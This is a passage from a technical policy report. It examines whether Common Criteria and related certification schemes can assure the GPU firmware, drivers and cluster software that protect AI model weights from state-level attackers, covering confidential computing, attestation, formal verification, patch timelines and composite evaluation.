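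Manufacturers can also rely on a narrow claim after a flaw appears. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to certificates of products with known vulnerabilities. In several, the argument was that the vulnerability was outside the target of evaluation, and the reasoning was in a confidential report. In one, the manufacturer left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to make sure it stayed switched off.

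A customer can catch this problem by comparing the security target with how the product will be used. This takes some expertise, and the boundaries are often vague. Janovsky and colleagues want manufacturers to define them more clearly and to publish their reasons for treating a vulnerability as out of scope.

**An assumption about the environment was false.** A product may do everything its maker claims and still fail if the site is not what the evaluators assumed. The certification report for one network camera stated that attackers had "no chance" to connect a malicious device to its local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the camera against an attacker on that network, which is where many attackers would start. One version of Windows was certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

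Laboratories can't ensure that a certificate's assumptions hold where customers install the product, because they don't see those sites. An official who authorizes a site can check the assumptions one by one, and the cross-domain regime requires tests at the site for this reason. Against a state, the check has to cover the staff as well. Green Hills assumed that the administrators of INTEGRITY-178B would be trustworthy, and an OC5 attacker can make that assumption false by bribing one of them, without needing a flaw in the product.

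## The GPU software stack and the checks it has had so far

An AI company can already buy certified encryptors and data diodes for the edge of its network. But model weights are used inside GPU servers, where firmware and software from several suppliers handle them. Much of this code is closed, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

### From the boot chip to the scheduler

A GPU server contains many small computers, each with its own code. Cisco's setup guide for one model covers separate firmware updates for the management controller, the startup code (BIOS), the GPUs, the programmable chips and the network adapters.

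The GPU has several processors of its own. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together how they start on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper, the sequence is as follows:

1. The GPU's first security processor checks the signature on its own firmware, using permanent code built into the chip. On some boards a separate Microchip controller checks it too.
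2. The NVIDIA driver on the host computer takes two more firmware images out of its own installation files and puts them in ordinary memory.
3. The security processor checks the signature on the first image and lets it run.
4. The first image loads and checks the second.
5. The second image runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip from then on.

The GPU's main control firmware typically comes with the driver, so a new driver can bring new GPU firmware. The team tested one driver with version 12.4 of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs, and a later driver with version 12.8. NVIDIA released these versions in March 2024 and January 2025, with two others in between, or about one every three months.

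The management controller is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators control the machine remotely, and accelerators can have one too. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes three flaws in the controller of AMD's MI300X accelerator, one of high severity and two of medium severity. One flaw let an attacker who already had privileges crash the controller's services by sending commands with certain special characters. The bulletin lists denial of service and data corruption as possible effects, but not data theft.

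Network cards also have their own firmware, and RAND named them alongside GPUs as a gap.

The next layers run on the server's main processors. The lowest are the kernel driver and the CUDA libraries, which turn a program's requests into work for the GPU. Above them are machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, which contain ready-made parts for building and training models. Operators usually package this software in containers, which separate programs that share one operating system.

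A scheduler then decides which machines run which jobs. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), reports that Slurm is common in clusters that resemble scientific supercomputers and that Kubernetes, which manages containers, is gaining ground. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker might break out of a container and reach the host machine or a neighbouring job's memory. An attacker who controls the scheduler might not need to break out, because he could start his own job on a machine that holds the weights.

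| Layer | Who can read the source | How new versions arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent startup code in the GPU | NVIDIA | It can't change after manufacture |
| Firmware of the GPU's security and control processors | NVIDIA | The control firmware comes with the driver |
| Server startup code and management controller | The supplier, though open-source versions exist | Separate updates |
| Network-card firmware | Usually the maker | Separate updates |
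| Kernel driver | Anyone, for NVIDIA's open version | Driver releases |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | NVIDIA | Several releases a year |
| PyTorch and similar libraries | Anyone | Several releases a year |
| Slurm and Kubernetes | Anyone | Three main Kubernetes releases a year |

The number of lines of code is only a rough guide to how hard a layer is to examine. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, but any one machine runs a small fraction of them. The number of ways to call a layer is often a better guide, because an EAL6 developer has to describe every interface completely. Gu and colleagues searched NVIDIA's development kit and extracted 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP. The filter for position reports, by comparison, accepts a single type of message with five fields.

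### What GPU confidential computing isolates

Whoever controls a server can normally read everything on it. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data from hostile administrators at the cloud provider, and from an attacker who has taken over the host operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. It is also meant to protect the data from someone who records the traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

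The GPU can do this only with a processor that supports confidential virtual machines, such as an Intel chip with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD chip with the equivalent feature. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never holds.

To load encrypted weights onto such a server in NVIDIA's design, software inside the confidential virtual machine decrypts them, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a staging buffer. An attacker on the host can read this buffer, which is in ordinary memory, but sees only encrypted data. The GPU copies the data out, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from reading that region.

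The weights are unencrypted in the protected region. NVIDIA relies on the firewall and does not encrypt GPU memory, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same team. The threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the connections inside, an attack the team calls highly impractical.

This assumption is less safe against a state than against a dishonest cloud administrator. An OC5 attacker could afford to ruin many GPUs while practising, but would still need to carry out the attack on a running GPU that holds the weights, inside a guarded building.

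Large models need many GPUs, so the links between them need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that confidential mode on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same system.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a Blackwell server with eight B300 GPUs and ran two-GPU confidential systems on it, but the host still ran the software that controls the NVLink switches. A customer could not verify that software, its configuration or the routes it had set up between GPUs. Encryption should limit what a wrongly routed connection reveals, but the customer has to trust the host to route connections correctly.

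Confidential mode also reduces performance. Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential computing company Phala, found that the GPU ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but the whole system produced 13–27% less output when running language models, mainly because data took longer to move between the virtual machine and the GPU. Each result came from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Much of the loss was recoverable. A new loader cut one model's load time from 287 seconds to 8.4, and changing one scheduling option closed 57% of the gap in one test. Operators therefore have good reason to rewrite the software that moves weights into the GPU, and customers have to trust that software.

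### How a GPU proves what it is running

Attestation is a device's signed report of the firmware and software it is running. A customer can use this report to check a GPU before sending it any weights.

NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation report. The report has 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

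A program in the confidential virtual machine first checks the certificates that link the GPU's keys to NVIDIA and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of correct hashes for that driver and firmware and compares them with those in the report. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

Passing this check is good evidence that the GPU runs firmware approved by NVIDIA, but it doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws. The check also depends on NVIDIA for the signing keys, the revocation service and the list of correct hashes. An attacker who could sign their own firmware with NVIDIA's keys and add its hashes to the list could pass the check.

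The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, is therefore large. It includes the GPU hardware and the firmware of its security and control processors, the main processor's confidential-computing firmware, and the software inside the virtual machine that handles the weights, including NVIDIA's driver. It excludes the host operating system, the hypervisor and the server's management controller, which can be a significant gain for a company that rents its machines.

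### What outside analysts could and could not establish

In 2025, Gu and colleagues tried to work out how confidential computing works on the H100, because NVIDIA had published little about its internal design. They read and modified the open-source kernel driver to see what it sent to the GPU. For the closed parts, they relied on NVIDIA's patents, white papers and talks, and said where they were guessing. In their 2026 paper, they also loaded modified libraries to observe the closed software indirectly.

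They confirmed much of the basic design. In one experiment, they acted as an attacker on the host and tried to read every position in the GPU's control registers, which host software uses to configure the chip. This took about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode.

The 0.02% amounts to 1,042 positions, and the researchers could not find out what most of them do. No public NVIDIA documentation explains them all. Almost every other position returned zero, so the team couldn't tell a protected register from one that doesn't exist.

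The team then looked at six ways that data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Data path | What the analysts found |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | The contents are encrypted, but an attacker can read other details and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The time a transfer takes can hint at its size |
| Reports of memory errors | An attacker can see when the GPU logs an error, which carries little risk |
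| Memory that the processor and GPU share | Some of the data that controls the queue of commands is unprotected, though signature checks may still block altered commands |
| Erasing GPU memory | An attacker can read the commands and may be able to tamper with the signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these findings amounts to a way of stealing model weights. They are mostly small leaks that would help an attacker follow what the GPU is doing, and the team reported them to NVIDIA. The sixth path matters most here because it carries the data that CUDA moves to the GPU, including model weights. The team could only infer how NVIDIA must protect this path for the design to work, and could not confirm that NVIDIA does so.

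An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents also disagreed about which processor in the GPU produces the attestation report. The researchers point out that this makes no difference to users, who have to trust both processors anyway. It would matter in an EAL6 evaluation, because the developer has to map all of the code to the design.

Their results also apply only to a single H100, because their system didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs. Part of the design has already changed in Blackwell, whose GSP can start through a different security processor.

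Analysts who publish their work do not have the source code for the closed parts, but a state may be able to steal it or recruit someone who has it. NVIDIA's own staff and a capable attacker may therefore be best placed to find a flaw in those parts.

### A protection profile that names GPUs

GPUs appear in one US Common Criteria document, NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), which lists them among the typical components of the servers, desktop computers, laptops and tablets it covers. NIAP started work on the profile in 2020 and published the current version, 2.0, on 16 April 2026.

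The target of evaluation is the whole computer with its firmware, explicitly including the management controller on a server. It excludes the operating system and applications, so a certificate would not cover the kernel driver, the CUDA libraries, the containers or the scheduler.

This boundary is hard to apply to a GPU because the GSP's firmware runs on the hardware, inside the target, but comes with the driver, which is outside it. A manufacturer and laboratory would have to decide which firmware the certificate covers, even though installing a new driver could replace it.

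The profile's nine threats are relevant to AI servers. They include malicious firmware updates, attackers who establish a permanent presence in the firmware, and physical attacks such as probing a chip. However, the profile also assumes that:

- the hardware was not compromised when it was built or on its way to the customer;
- the people who develop and build the product are not hostile;
- the administrators are trustworthy;
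- the manufacturer's main signing key is safe;
- the root of trust, the part that checks everything else at startup, has no malicious functions, "as their integrity cannot be verified".

These assumptions are normal for office computers, but they exclude many methods that an OC5 attacker would be likely to try, such as tampering with a shipment, recruiting an engineer or stealing a signing key.

The examination is also shallow. NIAP asks for a basic description of the product's interfaces and doesn't require the laboratory to read the source code. The laboratory tests the functions in the profile, searches public sources for known vulnerabilities, and then checks that the product resists an attacker with "basic" attack potential. That is the lowest grade on the points scale and far below the attack potential of a state.

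NIAP acknowledges this limit. It expects that exploiting most publicly known vulnerabilities will take more skill than a basic attacker has, and it doesn't expect laboratories to test for these vulnerabilities until it can give them suitable tools. Its reviewers also don't examine how the manufacturer develops its products, though the manufacturer must state how many days it takes to release a fix after a vulnerability becomes public.

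A manufacturer can get a certificate without meeting the profile's optional requirement for a trusted execution environment, the general name for a protected area like the one that confidential computing creates. Because the profile demands exact conformance, a manufacturer also can't add its own detailed claims about how a GPU protects weights.

It is unclear whether any maker of AI servers has used this profile, and the matching category on the NSA's components list is still empty. Even a server certificate would give little assurance about GPU firmware.

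### Firmware reviews without a pass or fail

In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, announced the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.) for checking data-centre firmware. Security companies review a manufacturer's firmware using a common method, so that each large customer doesn't need to commission its own audit.

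The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page lists two goals that certification schemes have struggled with: reducing manufacturers' objections to sharing source code with independent reviewers, and reviewing firmware updates continuously, when an audit might otherwise happen only at a device's launch.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the point of view of NCC Group, a security company that carries out the reviews. The manufacturer gives the reviewer design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewer uses these to write or check a threat model, which sets out who might attack the device and how.

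The review has up to three scopes, and each builds on the previous one:

- Scope 1 looks for flaws that could compromise a single component, and can include reading its source code.
- Scope 2 looks at how components interact and whether each one trusts the others for good reason.
- Scope 3 looks at physical attacks, and can include attempts to force errors or pick up secrets from a device's electrical signals.

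The manufacturer then fixes the problems, and the reviewer tests the fixes. If the manufacturer asks, the reviewer writes a short public report on that version of the firmware. For a later version, the reviewer receives the changes to the source code, design and documents and concentrates on what was added.

Kondziela and colleagues give two examples relevant to GPUs, although they name no products. In one device, the boundaries between the main system and a new trusted execution environment were unclear, so one could have been used to attack the other. In another, the reviewers tried to disrupt the main chip so that it would skip its firmware check at startup, and they quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

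These reviews go deeper than the NIAP profile in some ways, because the reviewers can read source code and attack the hardware. But a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail, and it doesn't set a minimum level of attacker that the device must resist. A report shows only that the review was done and which issues were still unresolved at the end.

The manufacturer also decides what becomes public. It can withhold a bad report, but then it can't claim the programme's endorsement. A reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the manufacturer didn't provide enough information. Customers should therefore read the published report for its scope and the remaining problems, and not rely on the endorsement alone.

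The suppliers' own descriptions can make this harder. AMI, which makes startup code and management-controller firmware for servers, completed reviews of its open-source editions of both in 2024. It describes the result as "OCP S.A.F.E Approved", which makes the review sound more like a passing grade than it is.

AMI's reviews cover two of the layers in an AI server. It is less clear whether the accelerators have been reviewed. AMD was one of the first manufacturers to join the programme, but it makes CPUs as well as GPUs, so its participation alone doesn't show that anyone has reviewed its GPU firmware.

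### What Intel and NVIDIA have tried to prove

Testing and code review can miss a flaw that appears only with an unusual input. Formal verification is meant to cover every possible input, and chip makers have begun to use it on their own firmware.

NVIDIA has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed to make it easier to prove properties of code. SPARK's tools can prove, for example, that a program has no buffer overflows, the most common kind of known flaw in certified products. To prove that the firmware enforces the right security rules, someone would also have to write those rules down and prove that the firmware follows them.

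Intel has published more detail about its TDX Module, the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines on its processors. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode on an Intel server depends on this module, so a flaw in it could expose the weights before they reach the GPU.

*From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) reports that Intel and two universities tested how well existing verification tools could handle the module. They turned 22 of the functions that outside software can call into 418 problems. Each problem described a range of possible inputs and conditions, and a tool had to determine whether the function handled errors properly. The team ran six leading tools, and at least one of them solved 59% of the problems.

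That left about 170 problems that no tool solved. Many failed because the tools couldn't read the code at all. Firmware often uses the same piece of memory in several ways to match the hardware's layout, and some tools misread this without reporting an error. Such a tool could report that a function is correct when it has checked something else. Several tool makers have started to fix these flaws.

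A second project, with Princeton University, looked at sequences of calls. Setting up a confidential virtual machine, for example, takes several calls in a fixed order, and making them in the wrong order can leave the machine in an invalid state. When the tools checked the whole sequence at once, they exceeded a two-hour limit every time.

The researchers solved this in two steps. They first proved a short contract for each function, of the form "if these conditions hold before the call, those conditions hold after it". They then replaced each function with its contract and checked the sequence, which also showed whether each call left the system in the state that the next one needed. The method worked for all eight sequences they tried, which covered 25 functions.

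These proofs cover chosen properties of part of the module. The researchers are still extending the method to several processor cores running at once, as they do in real servers, which is a common source of security flaws. The proofs also don't cover side channels, which are leaks through timing or other physical effects. Gu and colleagues cite four studies from 2023 to 2026 that found security flaws in TDX, including some that can be exploited through side channels.

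Intel has published the module's source code and the verification problems, so other researchers can repeat the work and look for mistakes. NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed, so outsiders can't check its proofs in the same way.

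## Whether any regime can certify a stack that keeps changing

A proof about Intel's TDX Module or a review of NVIDIA's firmware applies to the version that somebody examined, and the next driver release may bring different firmware. The case that no certification regime can cover such a stack has four steps:

1. A certificate covers one version of a product.
2. An evaluation takes longer than the gap between releases.
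3. Operators have to install critical security fixes within days.
4. An operator therefore runs either certified code with known flaws or fixed code without a certificate.

If a regime treats every new version as a new product, it can't keep a changing stack certified. Most regimes have some procedure for handling changes, though, and how much it helps depends on how fast the software changes and how closely evaluators have to look at each change.

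### How old the certified version would be

Let *T* be the number of months an evaluation takes and *R* the number of months between releases. Suppose the manufacturer submits every release on the day it comes out, and the laboratory evaluates the releases in parallel. Each version gets its certificate when it is *T* months old and remains the newest certified version until the next certificate arrives *R* months later. The certified version in use is therefore between *T* and *T* + *R* months old.

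Few manufacturers would pay to have every release evaluated, because about *T*/*R* evaluations would be running at any moment. If the laboratory instead takes one version at a time, it certifies the first after *T* months and then starts on the newest release. The first version stays in service until the second evaluation ends, when it is 2*T* months old. The certified version in service is therefore between *T* and 2*T* months old, plus up to *R* months if the release was not new when its evaluation began.

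NVIDIA releases a new version of CUDA about every three months, and Kubernetes has a main release about every four. The table combines these rates with three evaluation lengths: NIAP's limit of about six months, at most 18 months for the Fort Fox diode, and at least 32 months for INTEGRITY-178B.

| Software and length of evaluation | Age of certified version, all releases in parallel | Evaluations running at once | Age of certified version, one at a time |
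|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, 6 months | 6–10 months | 1 or 2 | 6–12 months |
| CUDA and driver, 6 months | 6–9 months | 2 | 6–12 months |
| CUDA and driver, 18 months | 18–21 months | 6 | 18–36 months |
| CUDA and driver, 32 months | 32–35 months | 10 or 11 | 32–64 months |

The estimates in the last two rows are optimistic for the GPU software because they are based on evaluations of a device that does almost nothing and of a small kernel. Under the bottom row's estimate, NVIDIA would have issued ten newer releases by the time the first certificate arrived.

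An old driver that experts examined for 32 months might be a better choice than last week's release if nobody has found a flaw in it since, but difficulties begin once someone does.

### When a critical fix arrives

At SL3 and above, RAND gives production systems seven days to install critical updates, and a system that misses the deadline loses access. At SL2 the limit is 21 days. Because the seven-day rule covers only critical updates, an operator can skip a release that merely adds features. This weakens the argument from release rates and makes the rate of critical fixes more important.

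RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading and widely studied library for encrypting internet connections. That is about one every five months in a single component.

Suppose a critical flaw arrives every *M* months and extending the certificate to a fixed version takes *C* months. After each fix, the operator runs uncertified code for *C* months. The operator therefore runs certified code with no known critical flaw for a fraction 1 − *C*/*M* of the time, or never if *C* is longer than *M*.

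At OpenSSL's rate, the operator would be covered about 96% of the time if each extension took one week and 42% if each took three months. If each took six months, the certificate would never catch up. Real flaws come in clusters, so the certificate would sometimes catch up during quiet periods. But a GPU server contains many components, and a critical fix to any of them would require an extension.

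How quickly a regime can extend a certificate after a fix matters more than how long the first evaluation takes. A regime with a slow first evaluation could still work if extensions were quick.

A security flaw that becomes public during the first evaluation also changes the product that the laboratory is examining. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2025) states that a certified product "shall not contain known unmitigated security-relevant vulnerabilities". If the manufacturer has released a patch, the product must include it. If not, the manufacturer can remove the affected function or switch it off.

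The Canadian scheme expects evaluations to finish within six months, because product life cycles can be short. This period starts only after the laboratory has completed its work on the security target, and laboratories can ask for more time. Where no suitable protection profile exists, the scheme normally accepts evaluations only up to EAL2 and considers EAL3 and EAL4 case by case, so its timeline is not evidence that an EAL6 evaluation could be as quick.

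### Minor and major changes

Assurance continuity is the Common Criteria procedure for extending a certificate to an updated version of a product without a completely new certification, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Assurance Continuity* (2025). The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) sets the minimum rules, and each member country can add to them (CCDB, *Assurance Continuity*, 2021). A newer edition of those rules appeared in February 2024.

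The European Commission (2025) sets out the steps for EUCC certificates:

1. The manufacturer writes an impact analysis report. It describes each change, identifies the design documents and other evidence that the change affects, and gives a conclusion about the effect on assurance.
2. The certification body checks the report and decides whether the change is minor or major.
3. If the change is minor, the certification body publishes a maintenance report and the existing certificate stands.
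4. If the change is major, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing any earlier results that still apply. The certification body then decides whether to issue a new certificate.

Step 1 of the argument is not strictly true, because a minor change doesn't need a new evaluation. A certificate can cover a series of versions, as long as the differences between them don't harm the assurance.

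The definitions limit how far this helps. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, which amended the scheme in December 2025, defines a major change as any that "may adversely impact the assurance" in the certificate. Editorial changes and product changes that don't affect the evidence behind the certificate are minor. The regulation gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, and even a small bug fix can count as major because its effects are hard to predict.

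The most urgent changes therefore go through the slowest procedure. This is reasonable because an exploitable flaw in a certified product means the earlier evaluation missed something, and the fix alters code that the product's security depends on. A quick check of the manufacturer's paperwork would be inadequate.

Fewer changes probably count as minor at higher assurance levels, too. At EAL6 the developer must map all the code to the design, so almost any code change affects the evidence, whereas at EAL2 the evaluators see much less of the design and many changes don't affect the evidence. A GPU driver that came with new control firmware would be hard to classify as a minor change at EAL6.

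Smartcard makers have an advantage here because European agencies and laboratories have worked out shared examples. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) gives practical cases of minor and major changes for smartcards and similar devices. GPU makers would start without such precedents and would have to argue over whether each release is a minor or major change.

The amended EU rules also let a certification body certify a product series, meaning products with the same functional basis whose hardware, firmware or software may differ. This might help a manufacturer that sells one GPU design in several forms. But series certification covers variation among products, and the rules do not present it as a way to avoid re-evaluation when a product changes.

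### Two maintenance cases

The security target for one product, Black Lantern, took 297 days to go from first draft to final version, according to its revision history. Black Lantern is a network appliance that protects communications and resists physical tampering, according to its maker, Guardtime Federal. The testing laboratory Leidos drafted the security target on 8 November 2021, revised it repeatedly during the evaluation, and finished it on 1 September 2022.

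The next entry, by Guardtime Federal (2024), is dated 29 April 2024, almost 20 months later. Its only stated purpose is to update the product's version identifier for assurance continuity, which suggests that the security claims stayed the same and that a developer can do some of this work itself. The history lists no update in between, so customers who wanted a certified version apparently had only the 2022 one for most of two years. NVIDIA would have released about six versions of CUDA in that time.

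Black Lantern was also an easier case than a GPU. The evaluation covered standard functions of a network device, such as handling administrator logins and checking updates. It excluded Black Lantern's special feature, a gateway for signing data with the help of a blockchain, and the anti-tamper measures that support it.

Another case shows that a change rated as minor can still matter to a customer. CCEVS, the US scheme that NIAP runs, approved a maintenance report for a product that checks requests for digital certificates. The manufacturer, ISC, had added an option to run the product outside its NIAP-compliant mode to serve older client programs. ISC rated the change as minor because the product behaves exactly as before in the compliant mode.

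The reasoning is correct, but a customer who chooses the other setting would be using a product with a maintained certificate in a mode the certificate doesn't cover. In a cluster with thousands of machines, an operator would have to check such settings on every machine after each update.

### Patching before the laboratory has finished

The EUCC scheme has a procedure for urgent fixes. A manufacturer can include its patching process in the original certification. The laboratory then checks that the manufacturer built the update mechanism as described and that it works as claimed. The laboratory also checks that changes to parts outside the target of evaluation can't affect the target's security. The certification report has to include the result.

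After certification, the manufacturer can issue patches under this process. What it must do within five working days depends on the patch.

| What the patch does | What the manufacturer does within five working days | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only functions outside the target of evaluation | Reports the patch to the certification body | It stays the same |
| Makes a kind of minor change agreed in advance | Sends the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body acts on a new version of it |
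| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Sends the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation, and may deploy it in the meantime | The certification body starts the related certification work |

The procedure doesn't cover one common kind of patch, a major change that fixes a newly found but non-critical flaw. Such a patch goes through the ordinary review of the certificate, and the manufacturer has no right under this procedure to deploy it early.

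This is the best answer any regime has to the dilemma in step 4. Five working days is usually one calendar week, which is also RAND's deadline for critical updates, so an operator could install a fix on time and stay within a certified process.

However, the procedure sets a deadline for sending the patch to the laboratory but none for the laboratory's work. Until the re-evaluation ends, the operator runs code that no independent examiner has approved. The certificate gives some assurance about how the manufacturer makes and delivers patches, but none yet about the patch itself.

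This is a good trade-off for most customers, because a known critical flaw is usually more dangerous than an unexamined fix from a competent manufacturer. It is a worse one against an OC5 attacker, who might recruit an engineer at the manufacturer or steal its signing key, then pass off a malicious patch as an urgent fix. The patch could be running on every customer's GPUs before the laboratory examined it.

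GPU firmware would also struggle to meet the condition about separate parts, because it comes with the driver.

### How the NSA and the cross-domain office handle change

The NSA updates its CSfC components list much more often than GPU makers release new versions, but listing a new version depends on the NIAP process. If the first layer of encryption has a flaw, the second should keep the data safe, so an operator can keep running the flawed component for a few days while fixing it. The second layer can't protect model weights inside a GPU, which needs them unencrypted.

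NIAP also discourages manufacturers from avoiding the problem by not updating a product. According to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, NIAP won't validate a product if it, or any component inside the target of evaluation, has reached the end of its supported life. It also removes validated products from its list when their support ends. To stay listed, a product needs regular updates, and each update raises the question of whether the certificate still applies.

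While auditing how the US Defense Department handled vulnerabilities in two Ivanti network-access products, the department's inspector general identified concerns with how NIAP evaluates and certifies commercial products for national security systems (DoD OIG, 2025). The CSfC programme relies on the same process for its components.

Cross-domain devices are the slowest to change, because fixing an approved device can require repeating part of the approval process. If the fix had to go back to the monthly advisory board and the support office had just missed the deadline for papers, the case would wait about six weeks for a meeting, not counting testing.

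Suppliers can accept this because the best cross-domain devices do little and have little code that could contain flaws. Putting CUDA or Kubernetes through the same process would mean waiting for a board several times a year.

### Approving the process instead of the version

Some US defence programmes use a different approach, called continuous authorization. Ordinarily, an official approves a system as it stands, and a large change can require a new decision. Under continuous authorization, the official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software. The team can then release new versions without seeking approval each time, as long as its checks keep passing and the official can see the results.

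This removes the version problem for the system as a whole, and it suits cluster software that an AI company writes or configures itself. RAND's lists already include suitable controls. From SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. From SL4, at least 24 hours must pass between proposing and submitting a change to software that accesses the weights, so that several people have time to notice anything malicious. SL3 also includes keeping a read-only "gold image" of all software that matters to the weights' security and comparing the running copies with it often.

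An AI company can't apply these controls to code it never sees. It can confirm that NVIDIA approved a new GPU firmware image, but it can't have two of its own reviewers check the source code, so continuous authorization of the closed layers amounts to trusting NVIDIA's process.

Continuous authorization also produces a different kind of evidence from an evaluation. A team's checks may be thorough, but they mostly look for known problems, and nobody outside the team has to spend months trying to break each release. Under the SL5 Task Force's draft, the accrediting official would be an employee of the AI company. Continuous authorization could therefore hide the weakness Nevo worries about, which is that a company judges how much security it can afford.

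Continuous authorization and product certification can work together, however. An official could require certificates for the parts that rarely change and accept evidence about process for the rest. This would be more honest than treating a product certificate as if it covered code that its evaluators never examined.

### Evidence ages even when the code does not change

A company could avoid much of the problem of changing software by keeping one version, but an evaluation also loses value over time because attackers improve.

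On the Common Criteria points table, a flaw that takes one expert seven months to find and use scores 25, just enough for the product to pass at EAL6 with the flaw still in it. Suppose AI tools later let the same expert do the work in one month, while the product and its certificate stay the same. The time score would fall from 19 to 4 and the total to 10, which is rated "enhanced-basic", and a product with this flaw would fail at EAL4. If the tools also let a merely proficient person do the work, the total would be 7, which is rated "basic".

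The expected pace of flaw discovery is already affecting guidance on updates. ENISA (2026), in a draft advisory on secure update mechanisms, cites press coverage of a British "AI patch wave", presumably a surge of fixes for flaws found by AI tools. The citation is a sign of concern and doesn't measure the effect, but even a modest increase would matter. If flaws in a component like OpenSSL came twice as often, one would arrive about every 11 weeks. A certificate extension that takes three months, which covered the component 42% of the time at the old rate, would then never catch up. One that takes a week would still cover it about 91% of the time.

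Manufacturers can also use AI tools to find flaws before release, and laboratories could use them to examine changes faster, which would shorten *C* as well as *M*. In a small product that seldom changes, the number of flaws may fall as people find and fix them, but software that gains new features every three months also gains new flaws. Better tools may therefore widen the gap between layers that suit certification and layers that don't.

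The EUCC scheme's procedure for unchanged products is called re-assessment. The laboratory that did the original evaluation repeats the work that new threats could affect, mainly the vulnerability analysis, and collects fresh evidence that the manufacturer has kept its development sites secure. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If the product fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

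A certificate holder can ask for a re-assessment when the certificate has less than nine months left, or at any time to confirm that the product still resists current attacks. French smartcard certificates issued in 2026 are valid for five years. A manufacturer has little commercial reason to ask for an early re-assessment, because it could lose the certificate, so customers facing a state adversary would need to insist on one.

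### Why certified parts do not make a certified cluster

Even if every layer had a current certificate, the cluster could still be insecure, partly because each certificate rests on assumptions about other layers. For example, GPU confidential computing depends on the processor's confidential-computing firmware to protect the virtual machine, and on the virtual machine's driver to set up the GPU correctly. A certificate for the GPU would include these requirements as assumptions, and someone would have to show that the processor, the driver and their settings meet them.

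Flaws also occur where parts meet. The Open Compute Project's reviewers found an unclear boundary between a device's main system and its trusted execution environment, which an examiner who looked at only one side could miss. Yin and Wang's server had a similar gap, because the software that controlled its GPU links was unverified.

Separate release schedules make the problem worse. If seven layers change independently and each has a valid certificate for its current version 90% of the time, all seven are covered at once only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If each layer has two certified versions in use, there are 128 combinations, and the laboratories will have tested very few of them.

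Smartcards have the most developed answer. ENISA's *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020), a draft of what became the EUCC scheme, describes composite evaluation as a way to use the results for one part directly when assessing a product made of several parts, often from different developers. For a bank card, it works roughly like this:

1. A laboratory evaluates the chip. Besides its full report, it writes a technical report for composite evaluation, with what the next laboratory needs to know.
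2. The chip maker gives the software developer guidance on using the chip securely, such as which functions resist power measurements.
3. The second laboratory checks that the card's software follows this guidance and that the chip provides what the software assumes.
4. The second laboratory attacks the finished card, with the chip and software working together.

The method includes attacking the finished card, a step that separate certificates leave out. It can still fail if the software developer misapplies the guidance and the second laboratory doesn't notice, as probably happened with the Minerva card.

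The EU's December 2025 rules list two sets of instructions for composite evaluation, one for each recent edition of Common Criteria, and both are for smartcards and similar devices. The rules list none for their second group, hardware with a protective enclosure such as payment terminals. Servers and GPUs have no group of their own.

Composite evaluation suits a smartcard because the parts form a simple stack. The software depends on the chip, the chip doesn't need the software to protect it, and the chip in a given card never changes. A GPU server's parts aren't ordered this way. The driver supplies the GPU with firmware, which the GPU uses to protect itself from the host. The scheduler decides which programs run beside the weights but relies on the operating system, which has its own updates.

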